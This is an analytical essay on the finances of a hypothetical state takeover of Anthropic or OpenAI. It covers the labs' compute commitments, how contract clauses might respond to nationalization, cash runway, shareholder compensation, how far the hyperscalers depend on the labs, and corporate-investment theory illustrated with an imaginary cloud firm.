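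The SpaceX contracts are similar in size but much easier to cancel. Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering everything in December 2026, after which the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is slightly more than the combined minimums for all three clouds, which average $34 billion a year. But Zinner explains that either company can cancel after the fixed periods, so SpaceX could give notice in early 2027 and have its machines back by the summer. The state could cancel just as easily, so most of the $120.5 billion is closer to an option than a debt. Anyone who wanted to keep a nationalized Anthropic supplied would have to start with these contracts, since they cover the largest block of computing that a supplier can clearly withdraw at short notice.

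Anthropic has also agreed to buy more capacity on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125–150 billion. The price depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver and how they deploy it. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations, so the cost probably comes on top of the $900.9 billion.

Under its newest arrangement, Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases what it needs from partners who find the land and power and run the data centers. Forlini describes this as a way to rely less on companies that compete with Anthropic and might put their own computing needs first. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Even under this arrangement, the state would get leases, not data centers. The leases would be more useful than a cloud contract because Anthropic would choose the sites and equipment and would not be renting from a competitor.

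Some creditors are hard to identify from the prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the 10 November version with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found eighteen relationships, of which both sides named only four. For instance, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai, which does not appear in the prospectus. An earlier Cape Fear Advisors post, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found a twenty-year lease of a Kentucky data center site in the filings of the site's owner, TeraWulf.

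AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists signed contracts for computing power. Its figure for Anthropic is $671.5 billion, which covers less than the company's own total. It classes $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable, except for breaches and undelivered blocks, and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. A state that took the company and wanted to shrink it could probably escape a good part of the $900.9 billion, but it would still owe several hundred billion dollars.

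### Whether a takeover would break the contracts

Many commercial contracts have a change-of-control clause, which lets one side end the contract or demand repayment if the other side gets a new owner. Some also excuse a company from its obligations when a government intervenes. Either clause could let Amazon stop serving a nationalized Anthropic.

The cloud contracts are not public, so neither is any such clause in them. Rijo went through the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with the October version. They include a credit agreement, a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, but no cloud contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the exhibits, including prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's money. The cloud contract terms that have come out mostly concern Anthropic's right to leave, but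 Google and Amazon may also have that right.

Lenders commonly require repayment when a borrower changes owners, so a takeover could trigger early repayment under the credit agreement. For a company with $249.5 billion in hand, that would be a nuisance, but losing a cloud contract would be far worse.

Whether the state kept Anthropic's supplier contracts would also depend on how it took over. If it acquired the shares, Anthropic would remain the same legal company, and its contracts would normally continue unless a clause provided otherwise. If it moved the models and staff into a new federal agency, the agency would generally need each supplier's consent to take over a contract. Amazon could then ask for a higher price, or refuse. A government that cared about computing capacity would therefore have good reason to buy the shares and keep the existing company.

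A takeover could also cut off money that the suppliers have promised. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as it and Anthropic reach targets for computing capacity. Since the listing, Amazon receives shares in return, and a state that wanted to own all of Anthropic could hardly keep issuing them. Google promised up to $20 billion through 2030 if Anthropic meets revenue targets. That sum falls by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the listing. Google did buy shares then, so the amount still on offer is probably smaller.

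Losing Broadcom's financing would hurt less. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. The Treasury borrows at far lower rates, so a state owner would do better to pay the rent in cash.

### How long the cash would last

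One fear in earlier arguments about a takeover was that Congress would have to fund Anthropic's compute contracts. The published figures allow a rough test. Suppose the state took the company with its $249.5 billion intact, and revenue stayed flat from then on. Computing would cost $70.7 billion in the first year and about $117 billion a year after that. Other costs would add about $23 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge.

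On those assumptions, Anthropic would use up around $26 billion in the year to September 2027 and $72 billion a year after that. It would run out of money near the end of 2030. If revenue halved on the day of the takeover and stayed at that level, it would run out in the middle of 2029, and the shortfall by the end of 2030 would be about $154 billion.

Both cases are crude because they spread the later bills evenly and omit two things: the extra Google chips, which would make the money run out sooner, and any savings from canceling the SpaceX contracts, which would make it last longer. But they suggest that a nationalized Anthropic could pay its existing suppliers for more than two years without an appropriation, even after a severe loss of customers. The hyperscalers would mainly risk losing the contracts that Anthropic would otherwise have signed next.

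All of this depends on the state keeping the $249.5 billion in the company. After the acquisition, Congress might want to spend that cash on something else.

In a December 2025 talk reported by EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. He gave the talk before Anthropic signed the Google and Amazon contracts in the table. The plan covers ordinary bad luck in the market, which is a different kind of risk from a government takeover that drove away customers and staff in the same month.

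### OpenAI

OpenAI is harder to assess because it has not published a prospectus. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and said then that its revenue was about $2 billion a month. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue has probably grown since March, so the gap may be narrower than these figures imply.

The contracts are on a similar scale. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in OpenAI contracts, including some amounts that are upper limits. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together, or about $138 billion from OpenAI after subtracting Anthropic's minimum.

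OpenAI has signed for slightly more computing than Anthropic on the same ledger, but appears from outside to have much less revenue to pay for it. Its commitments were about thirty times its annualized March revenue, compared with ten times for Anthropic in the third quarter. Even if OpenAI's revenue has doubled since March, the ratio would be about fifteen. A state that took OpenAI would therefore be more likely to need public money for compute bills, and to need it sooner, than one that took Anthropic.

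The state would also know less about what it owed. AIStockWire pieced together the OpenAI figures largely from suppliers' disclosures, and most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms. The government could demand to see the contracts before it acted, but taxpayers and the hyperscalers' shareholders would have to guess what they say.

### Paying the owners

Taking over Anthropic could cost far more than the cash the company holds. Its IPO price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about what the four hyperscalers would spend on capex in two years at their 2026 pace. A government that paid this price would get $249.5 billion back in cash but gain no large data centers. The price may also be too low, since the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares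 close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

A good part of the payment would go to the companies that build the data centers. Amazon and Google own nearly 30% of Anthropic, a stake that Lichtenberg valued at more than $300 billion at the offer price. Multiplying their percentages by $1.5 trillion gives about $425 billion, probably because the two counts include different notes and options. Amazon had invested $18 billion, according to EconoTimes, so most of its payment would be profit, and the Treasury would recover some of that through corporate income tax.

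Hyperscalers own part of OpenAI as well. Microsoft announced a stake of roughly 27% when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Assuming that only the March fundraising has diluted this stake since, Microsoft would now own about 23%, worth nearly $200 billion at the March valuation. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, part of it subject to conditions.

Compensation at market prices would therefore give the hyperscalers cash for shares they could otherwise sell only gradually. For Amazon and Google, the lower estimate of $300 billion is about 70% of their planned capex for 2026. The largest private builders of computing capacity could therefore have more money to build it after a takeover meant to bring AI under public control.

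Confiscation would have the opposite effect on their balance sheets and hardly any immediate effect on their operating cash flow, because the shares bring in no cash until someone sells them. The comparison of legal routes covers whether the Constitution would allow it. Amazon could also keep part of Anthropic's income even if the state cancelled its shares. Zinner reports that Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free notes, and that when they fall due it can choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

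Even a government that meant to pay fairly would have trouble valuing those notes. Exchanging all of Amazon's notes for shares would raise its holding by about nine percentage points, worth roughly $135 billion at the offer price. Amazon had not exchanged the older notes because that would have put it over an ownership cap, which it has the right to waive. The state would owe Amazon $6.2 billion if it treated the notes as loans, and many times that if it treated them as shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that the values Amazon and Anthropic give the same notes in their own accounts differ by $15.7 billion.

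## Measuring how far the hyperscalers depend on the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic account for between 40% and 46% of the contracts that the big American cloud companies have signed but not yet fulfilled. They account for a much smaller share of those companies' current revenue. Microsoft, the only one that publishes this share, got 11% of its revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI probably also supplied between a quarter and two-fifths of the past year's growth in Microsoft's cloud sales. People often quote one of these figures to refute another, but all three can be right because they measure different things, namely unfulfilled contracts, current revenue and growth.

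For example, suppose Harbor's older computing customers pay $30 million a year on one-year contracts, while Finch has signed to pay $50 million over five years. On the day the new hall opens, Harbor's backlog is $80 million, and Finch's contract is 63% of it. Over the next year, Finch pays $10 million of the $40 million that Harbor earns from renting out computers, or 25%. Harbor's rental revenue was $30 million the year before, so all of the growth comes from Finch. Finch's payments are only 9% of Harbor's total revenue, which includes advertising sales.

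A takeover that stopped Finch's payments would cost Harbor only that 9%, but it would end all the growth that gave Harbor a reason to build.

### Share of backlog

The best-known figure, from spring 2026, is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts made up about half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, quotes it from a report by The Information. The combined backlog has since grown to about $2.4 trillion, and the two labs' share appears to have fallen a little.

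| $ billion | Backlog | Known lab contracts | Lab share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 677 | 295 | 44% |
| Oracle | 638 | 300 | 47% |
| Amazon Web Services | 578 | 248 | 43% |
| Google Cloud | 514 | 121 | 24% |
| Total | 2,407 | 964 | 40% |

The Microsoft and Amazon backlogs are end-of-September figures from Microsoft and from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. The other two are slightly older and come from Evans (2026), *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*. 王 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*, gives Google's September backlog as 3.7 trillion, presumably in yuan. That would be somewhat over $500 billion and would barely change the total. The lab column combines Anthropic's minimum commitments with AIStockWire's figures for OpenAI's contracts.

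These contract sizes are only roughly comparable with the backlogs, because OpenAI has already used up part of what it signed for and some of the amounts are upper limits. The Microsoft figure could be too low. A Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives in February put OpenAI at 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, or about $281 billion, which is more than the $250 billion counted here.

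Google's row is the least reliable. The Information reported that Anthropic would spend about $200 billion with Google over five years, which was more than 40% of Google's backlog at the time. Anthropic later published a minimum of $121.3 billion. Some of the gap may be the extra TPU capacity that Anthropic has agreed to buy for an estimated $125–150 billion. If Google includes that capacity in its backlog, the labs' share of it is around half, and their share of the four companies' total backlog is about 46%.

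Evans thinks people worry too much about these percentages, because a large and varied set of business customers supports the labs' spending. OpenAI's revenue chief said in June that the company had two million business customers. This is good evidence that the labs have real income, but it is less reassuring about a takeover, because nationalization itself might drive customers away.

The other 60% of the backlog still comes to more than $1.4 trillion, though not all of it is from ordinary businesses. Meta, for instance, recently signed with AWS.

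### Share of revenue

Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, so accounting rules treat OpenAI as a related party and require Microsoft to publish what it earns from the lab. MZ (2026) calculates that this was $24.1 billion, or 11.2% of Microsoft's cloud revenue, in the year to June 2026. MZ spent nine years at Microsoft, mostly selling Azure contracts, and still owns Microsoft shares.

The pace has picked up since. OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, which is more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface computers. The share depends heavily on what one divides by:

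| OpenAI's $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 | $ billion | OpenAI as a percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Microsoft revenue | 92.3 | 11% |
| Microsoft Cloud, which includes Office subscriptions | 63.9 | 16% |
| Azure | 33.2 | 30% |

Azure is the most relevant of the three for a question about data centers, but 30% is too high for OpenAI's share of it. The $10 billion includes the portion of its own sales that OpenAI pays Microsoft under their partnership, and Microsoft doesn't report those payments separately. MZ guesses that they came to a few billion dollars over the last fiscal year. If they were $1 billion in the third quarter, OpenAI's share of Azure would be 27%.

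A fourth figure that adds to the confusion is the share of Microsoft's AI revenue that comes from OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports that Microsoft's filings suggest this share is around 70%. The figure leaves out nearly everything else Microsoft sells, including ordinary cloud computing, so it is little help in judging whether Microsoft could pay for a building.

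OpenAI also pays in arrears. It owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6.0 billion in June, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about 66 days of bills at the third-quarter rate. If a takeover froze OpenAI's payments, Microsoft would go unpaid for roughly this much work it had already done, equal to an eighth of its operating cash flow that quarter.

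Amazon publishes nothing comparable, but Anthropic's accounts set an upper limit on its share of AWS's sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing from all its suppliers, while AWS's sales were roughly $80 billion. Even if all of that spending had gone to AWS, it would have made up only 11% of AWS's sales. OpenAI also pays AWS, but neither OpenAI nor Amazon has said how much.

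The labs' spending forecasts allow a rough estimate of how far the three clouds together depend on them. Parekh quotes The Information's reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, and that Anthropic had projected more than $20 billion before its revenue took off. The combined $65 billion is about 15% of what AWS, Azure and Google Cloud would sell in a year at their third-quarter pace. Anthropic may well have spent more than it forecast, which would raise that share, but some of the labs' money goes to Oracle, SpaceX and other suppliers, which lowers it.

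None of this counts the money the clouds make by reselling the labs' models. At the end of 2025, Anthropic expected cloud companies to keep nearly $2 billion from sales of Claude in 2026 and another $6 billion in 2027. The labs' models also bring the clouds other business, though outsiders can't measure how much. 鲍 reports that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses use Claude and other companies' models. Some of them presumably came to AWS for Claude and then bought storage and ordinary computing too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to exist within two or three years and most companies to use several of them. If he is right, the clouds should depend less on any one lab for this other business.

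### Share of growth, and the 69% error

Growth is harder to measure than revenue because it requires two years of figures, and Microsoft has published only one full year of OpenAI's payments. MZ estimated the missing year from a report that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in calendar 2025. OpenAI's spending was rising quickly, so MZ put its payments for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025 at $10–15 billion. On that estimate, payments rose by $9–14 billion to the $24.1 billion that Microsoft published.

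Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* puts Microsoft Cloud revenue at $168.9 billion for fiscal 2025. Revenue was about $215 billion in fiscal 2026, an increase of about $46 billion, and OpenAI supplied 20–31% of that growth. MZ's full range goes up to 46% because it also covers a narrower definition of the cloud business, which implies growth of about $31 billion. That definition is presumably the Intelligent Cloud segment, where Microsoft reported Azure until it reorganized its accounts.

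MZ uses the lower range, 20–31%, in its conclusion. The narrower definition seems better for data centers, because Office subscriptions don't need many AI chips. OpenAI supplied about 30–46% of the growth under that definition, although its revenue-sharing payments again inflate this figure somewhat.

Many commentators have used a much larger number, 69%. MZ reproduced it by dividing $17.2 billion by the $24.8 billion increase in Intelligent Cloud revenue, which grew from $95.6 billion in calendar 2024 to $120.4 billion in 2025. A related claim is that the segment grew only 8% without OpenAI. That figure comes from subtracting $17.2 billion from the 2025 revenue and comparing the result with the 2024 revenue, from which nothing is subtracted.

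Both calculations count everything OpenAI paid in 2025 as new revenue, but OpenAI was already paying Microsoft billions of dollars in 2024. Suppose Finch pays Harbor $8 million one year and $12 million the next, while Harbor's total sales rise from $110 million to $120 million. Finch supplied $4 million of the $10 million increase, or 40%. The method behind the 69% figure would divide Finch's whole $12 million by $10 million, putting its share of the growth at 120%.

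MZ estimates that OpenAI paid Microsoft $6–13 billion in 2024. Those payments rose by $4–11 billion in 2025, which is 17–45% of the segment's growth. With OpenAI's payments excluded from both years, the segment grew by 15–25%, which is slower but still healthy.

More recent results suggest that the dependence has increased since MZ wrote in August. Microsoft Cloud revenue was $14.8 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. OpenAI's bill for the earlier quarter is unknown, but the bill was rising and averaged $6 billion a quarter over the fiscal year that began then, so that quarter's bill was probably between $4 billion and $6 billion. The increase to $10 billion would then account for 27–41% of Microsoft Cloud's growth. It would account for 37–56% of Azure's growth of about $10.8 billion, again before subtracting the revenue-sharing payments.

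We still can't tell from these percentages how much Microsoft would have grown without OpenAI. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. When a cloud is sold out, a customer's share of growth partly reflects who got the machines first. Without OpenAI, Microsoft might have rented some of the machines OpenAI used to other customers.

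### When the money arrives

A contract that pays out over ten years adds as much to the backlog as one of the same value that pays out next year. Amazon publishes the average remaining life of AWS's contracts, weighted by contract size, which helps to distinguish the two. It rose from 4.0 years in June 2025 to 6.4 years in June 2026.

The newly added contracts must be longer still, since the average includes the old ones. MZ estimated their length by multiplying dollars by years. AWS's backlog went from $195 billion at an average of 4.0 years, or 780 billion dollar-years, to $496 billion at 6.4 years, or 3,174 billion, a year later. Dividing the increase of 2,394 billion dollar-years by the $301 billion of added backlog gives just under eight years. This method assumes that the old contracts did not change during the year, but customers used up part of them and the rest got closer to expiring.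 Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 7.0 and 7.9 years.

MZ draws a strong conclusion from this. If a customer spends evenly over ten years, the average dollar arrives after five. For it to arrive after eight, spending would have to grow by about 61% a year, and the first year would bring in only half a percent of the total, or $1.5 billion of the $301 billion.

That conclusion depends on what Amazon means by remaining life. MZ takes it to be the time until the average dollar arrives, but it could equally be the time until the contracts end. In that case, eight years is about what one would expect from a mix of ten-year contracts like Anthropic's and some shorter ones, and the figure can't be used to infer when customers will spend the money during those contracts. If they spent the $301 billion evenly over eight years, AWS would receive about $38 billion a year, or a fifth of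 its current sales.

Anthropic's payment schedule fits an even spread better than MZ's very steep curve. About half of its $900.9 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030, although the SpaceX contracts shift that schedule earlier. The schedule for AWS is probably somewhere between the two. In the many large cloud commitments MZ signed at Microsoft, customers did start slowly, because each project had to move to the cloud before it used any computing.

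The other companies disclose more clearly when they expect their backlog to become revenue. Microsoft used to expect about 40% within a year. That share fell to 25% in the quarter when OpenAI's $250 billion commitment was added to the backlog, and has since recovered to 30%. In February, Advisor Perspectives reported that Oracle expected only 10% of its backlog to become revenue within a year and another 30% over the following two years. Alphabet expects a little over half within two years, by far the fastest of the three.

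The hyperscalers have to build before any of this money reaches them, and their customers have paid very little in advance. Amazon held $24.9 billion in prepayments in June, including Prime memberships. Even if all of it were for cloud computing, it would cover only 5% of AWS's backlog. Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment held $14.9 billion in prepayments, against a backlog of $678 billion at the time.

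Some of the later money may never come. In the same quarter that it added OpenAI's commitment, Microsoft began to warn in its filings that estimates of its backlog involve judgments about "potential renegotiation of commitments". Companies include such cautious wording for many reasons, so it doesn't show that Microsoft expects OpenAI to pay less. But it fits MZ's experience with customers that fell short of their commitments. Microsoft's contracts always allowed it to demand the money, but it rarely did, and the two sides normally used the shortfall to bargain over the next contract.

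### Google's unnamed customer

MZ considers Google Cloud the most dependent of the three large clouds, mainly because UBS estimates that the labs will supply 27% of its revenue in 2026. If that is right, the labs supplied about 40–53% of Google Cloud's growth over the year to June. Alphabet doesn't name its largest cloud customer in its filings, so outsiders can't confirm either number.

The 27% is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts. Google Cloud took in about $45 billion in the first half of 2026, and 27% of that is about $12 billion. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing in those six months, across Google, Amazon and all other providers. Even if Google had received all of it, Anthropic would have supplied only 20% of Google Cloud's revenue. If Google received half, the share would be 10%.

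For the first half of the year, 10–20% seems more believable than 27%, and the estimate of the labs' share of growth would have to come down as well. UBS could still be right for the whole year, because Anthropic's bills are rising steeply, OpenAI may be spending a good deal with Google, and Google may count what its own customers pay for Claude.

Google's figures became harder to interpret in the third quarter. Its cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and sales of complete TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor", according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*. Google earns revenue from a rented chip over several years, but it books the revenue from a sold chip more or less at once and has to find another buyer to match that revenue the next quarter. A lab that buys TPU systems can therefore account for a large share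 of one quarter's growth and almost none of the next quarter's.

Alphabet's backlog also needs to be read with care. In August, MZ calculated that the backlog should bring in about $130 billion a year over two years, roughly 30% more than Google Cloud's sales rate at the time, and took this as a sign of heavy reliance on one customer. By September, Google Cloud was selling at a rate of $123 billion a year, so most of that gap has closed. Alphabet also began counting contracts of a year or less in early 2026, which added an unknown amount to its backlog without any new business.

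### Oracle and Meta

Oracle is the clearest case of a company whose building program depends on a lab. Its backlog was $638 billion in June, and OpenAI's contract for about $300 billion is close to half of that. The contract is also more than four times Oracle's revenue of $67.4 billion for the fiscal year that had just ended. Aesop Academy reports that Oracle expects about $70 billion of net capex in its current fiscal year and plans to raise about $40 billion of new debt and equity to help pay for it.

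Oracle is spending more on construction than its total revenue last year, and more than half of the money comes from outside the company. Its older software business is profitable but far too small to fund a program of this size. If lenders doubted that OpenAI would pay its rent, Oracle would have to cut back much sooner than Microsoft would. S&P has already lowered Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk.

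Many of Oracle's AI customers pay for the chips in advance or bring their own, a protection that the larger clouds mostly lack. Oracle therefore has less of its own money in the chips than the size of the contracts suggests, though it would still be left with the buildings and the debt.

Meta is at the other extreme, with nearly all of its revenue coming from advertising. Its other sales came to $1.5 billion in the third quarter, so the labs could have supplied at most 2.4% of its revenue, and in practice Meta sells them little or nothing. It competes with them through its in-house lab, and its planned capex for 2026 is about a fifth of the four hyperscalers' combined total. A takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly affect the income that funds this spending. Meta's free cash flow is slightly negative, so it also depends on lenders, but their willingness to lend rests mainly on confidence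 in its advertising business.

The three large cloud providers fall between these two. Each has a major lab as a customer and another business that would keep earning money without the lab.

### Comparing the labs' rent with the hyperscalers' spending

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year. The three companies plan to spend about $590 billion on capex in 2026 (using the midpoint of Alphabet's range), so the minimums equal about 6% of that amount.

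| $ billion | Anthropic's minimum, yearly average | Capex planned for 2026 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 17 | 200 | 8% |
| Amazon | 11 | 220 | 5% |
| Microsoft | 7 | 170 | 4% |
| All three | 34 | 590 | 6% |

Capex is the full price of a machine in the year a hyperscaler buys it. Anthropic pays rent over the machine's working life, and part of that rent goes on electricity, staff and profit. The 6% figure therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic pays for 6% of the construction, or that losing it would eliminate 6% of the data centers.

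An assumption about prices lets us convert yearly rent into the equipment spending it supports. Suppose a cloud company charges $1.50 in rent over six years for every dollar it spends on equipment, with the extra 50 cents covering its running costs and profit. Each dollar of equipment then earns 25 cents a year, so $34 billion of yearly rent supports $136 billion of equipment. That is 23% of the three companies' planned capex for 2026, nearly four times the simple ratio.

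The $1.50 is a guess, and buildings last far longer than six years, so the result could easily be off by a third. The result also covers a whole stock of machines, some already running, that the companies build once and then replace as they wear out. After that, replacing a sixth of the stock each year would cost about $23 billion, or 4% of the 2026 plan. Anthropic therefore matters most to the hyperscalers while they are still building for it.

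OpenAI is paying Microsoft about $40 billion a year, which on the same assumption would support up to $160 billion of equipment. Adding this to Anthropic's minimums gives nearly $300 billion, or about half of one year's capex at the three clouds. That total excludes OpenAI's contract with Amazon and anything Anthropic buys above its minimums. Some of the three companies' spending is not for AI, so the labs' share of the AI part must be higher than these ratios.

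## Predicting what the hyperscalers would do after a lab-only takeover

If a nationalized OpenAI had paid Microsoft nothing in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's operating cash flow would still have covered its data center spending. Microsoft might order fewer machines anyway, because it would already own many that had no paying customer. Predicting the response to a takeover therefore requires estimating both how much the hyperscalers could spend and how much they would want to spend.

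### How much they could spend

Every dollar of capex has to come from somewhere, so for any company and any period:

Capital expenditure = operating cash flow + net outside finance − payouts − additions to savings

Net outside finance is new loans and share sales minus repayments, and payouts are dividends and buybacks. In Harbor's second year the sum is 40 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 55. Alphabet took in $42.3 billion from its businesses in the third quarter and raised $41.1 billion from outside, before repayments. It spent $51.4 billion of the combined $83.4 billion on capex, so the other $32.0 billion went to some mix of dividends, repayments, investments and savings.

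A lab-only takeover could change several of these amounts at once. Lost rent would lower operating cash flow, and nervous lenders would provide less outside finance, but compensation for the hyperscalers' stakes in the labs would add to the hyperscalers' savings. The equation can't predict what a company will do, because it holds whatever the company decides. If Alphabet lost $4 billion of rent, it could borrow $4 billion more and build what it had planned, or build $4 billion less.

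### Whether the source of the money matters

According to one theory of investment, Alphabet would borrow. In this theory, a company invests in any project it expects to earn more than the cost of funding it, whether the money comes from customers or lenders. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that this follows if capital markets work without friction.

The rival theory is that outside money costs a company more than its own cash. Managers know more about the business than investors do and prefer to sell shares when the price is too high, so investors pay less for new shares. Lenders charge extra for the risk of default. A company that earns less cash will therefore build less, even if its projects are just as good.

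Suppose Harbor can build up to six halls at $10 million each, and each hall earns less than the one before because Harbor serves the best customers first. Its shareholders could earn 8% elsewhere, so it should not spend their cash on anything that earns less.

| Yearly return | With Finch | Without Finch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First hall | 20% | 16% |
| Second hall | 16% | 12% |
| Third hall | 13% | 9% |
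| Fourth hall | 11% | 7% |
| Fifth hall | 9% | 5% |
| Sixth hall | 7% | 3% |

If outside money also costs 8%, Harbor builds five halls with Finch and three without, however much its advertisers pay. If outside money costs 10% and Harbor has $40 million of its own, it builds four halls with Finch, because it would have to borrow at 10% for a fifth hall that earns 9%. With another $10 million from advertisers, it would build the fifth. Without Finch, Harbor builds three halls and has $10 million of its original $40 million left over.

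Economists write the general problem as choosing an investment I to maximize

f(I)/(1 + r) − I − C(e), where e = I − w

Here f(I) is what an investment of I pays back a year later, r is the return shareholders require, w is the company's own cash, e is the money it raises outside, and C(e) is the extra cost of raising it. The company should keep investing until one more dollar brings back, in today's money, that dollar plus the extra cost of raising it. If outside money carries no extra cost, w doesn't affect how much the company invests. Otherwise, a company with more cash raises less outside, which lowers the extra cost and makes more projects worth building. A takeover would lower w by the lost rent, but it would also lower f for every building meant for a lab.

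Companies may also spend in line with their cash because managers enjoy running large companies. Such managers would build Harbor's fourth hall even without Finch, because the $10 million is available. If hyperscaler executives think this way, they would respond to a takeover by borrowing less but would keep spending roughly what their businesses bring in.

### What oil companies did in 1986

The oil price collapse of 1986 was an unusually good test of whether cash earned in one business affects investment in another. Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) examined 26 large companies that owned oil operations alongside other businesses, such as chemicals and department stores. Cheaper oil did not make a department store a worse investment, and it should have helped a chemical plant that used oil as a raw material. If these businesses invested less anyway, a plausible cause was a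 shortage of cash at the parent company.

The oil companies cut their non-oil investment significantly compared with the median in each industry, and the cuts fell mostly on units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985. The average cut was about 1.5% of a unit's sales.

Schnure (1997), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, questioned in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* whether cash had anything to do with it. He reasoned that if the companies had plenty of cash in 1985 and ran short in 1986, their cash flow must have fallen by more than their total investment did. That was true of only 12 of the 26 companies. Cash flow rose at six, including DuPont, which cut its capex by $309 million even though its cash flow rose by over $750 million. Seven others cut investment by more than they lost in cash flow, and one increased investment.

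Most of the 26 also had money to spare. Together they held $31.5 billion in cash and securities, over a quarter more than in 1985, and more than half bought back shares in 1986. Schnure also doubted that the non-oil units had been overspending. Only five of the 39 had invested more than their pretax income in 1985, compared with 69% of the firms in the same industries.

These figures weaken Lamont's explanation more than his finding. Non-oil units did invest less than their industries, and later studies found similar links between divisions at other kinds of companies. But few of the oil companies can have been forced to make the cuts, and headquarters may just have become stricter about spending after a bad year.

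The oil price collapse in Lamont's study hit the business that earned the money. A lab-only takeover would leave advertising and retail alone and hit a customer of the cloud business, which spends the money. The study is therefore a better guide to how a slump in search advertising would affect data centers than to the effects of a takeover. AWS, which spends more on capex than it takes in from sales, resembles the subsidized units that bore most of the cuts in the study.

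Jeremy Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) models how headquarters chooses between divisions. Headquarters can move money from one division to another because it controls both, which a bank lending to two separate companies can't do. Stein calls this "winner-picking". If Harbor's advertising and computing businesses could each borrow $10 million alone, Harbor could borrow $20 million against both and spend it all on the better project. This can make the company more valuable even if it can't raise more in total than the two businesses could separately.

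Winner-picking explains how search advertising pays for data centers, and why a forced separation of AI from the other businesses would matter. It also means that the data centers get the money only for as long as Alphabet's management thinks they are the best use of it. A takeover of Anthropic could change management's mind even if Google kept all its advertisers. Alphabet might then give the money to Google DeepMind or to its shareholders.

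### Three ways to treat the contracts

The state could honor a lab's contracts, pay half of what the lab owed under them, or cancel them. Third-quarter figures for Microsoft and Alphabet show roughly how each choice would affect their cash. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter. For Alphabet, the best available proxy is Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google, which averages about $4.2 billion a quarter. The table leaves out Anthropic's contract with Microsoft because it began only in November.

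| $ billion a quarter | Microsoft | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cash flow | 58.0 | 42.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 39.4 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow if the state honors the contracts | 18.6 | −9.1 |
| If it pays half | 13.6 | −11.2 |
| If it cancels and the machines stand idle | 8.6 | −13.3 |
| If it cancels and other customers replace 60% of the rent | 14.6 | −10.8 |

These figures somewhat overstate the losses, because idle machines use less electricity and lower profits mean lower taxes.

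If the state honored the contracts, the hyperscalers would have as much cash as before, and possibly a more reliable customer. Their capital spending would then depend on whether they expected the state to sign more contracts. OpenAI supplied between a quarter and two-fifths of Microsoft's recent cloud growth, but it would stop adding to that growth if the state paid every bill and never ordered more capacity. In that case, Microsoft would have no reason to start new buildings for OpenAI. It would still finish those already under way, so the takeover might have no visible effect on capital spending for a year or more.

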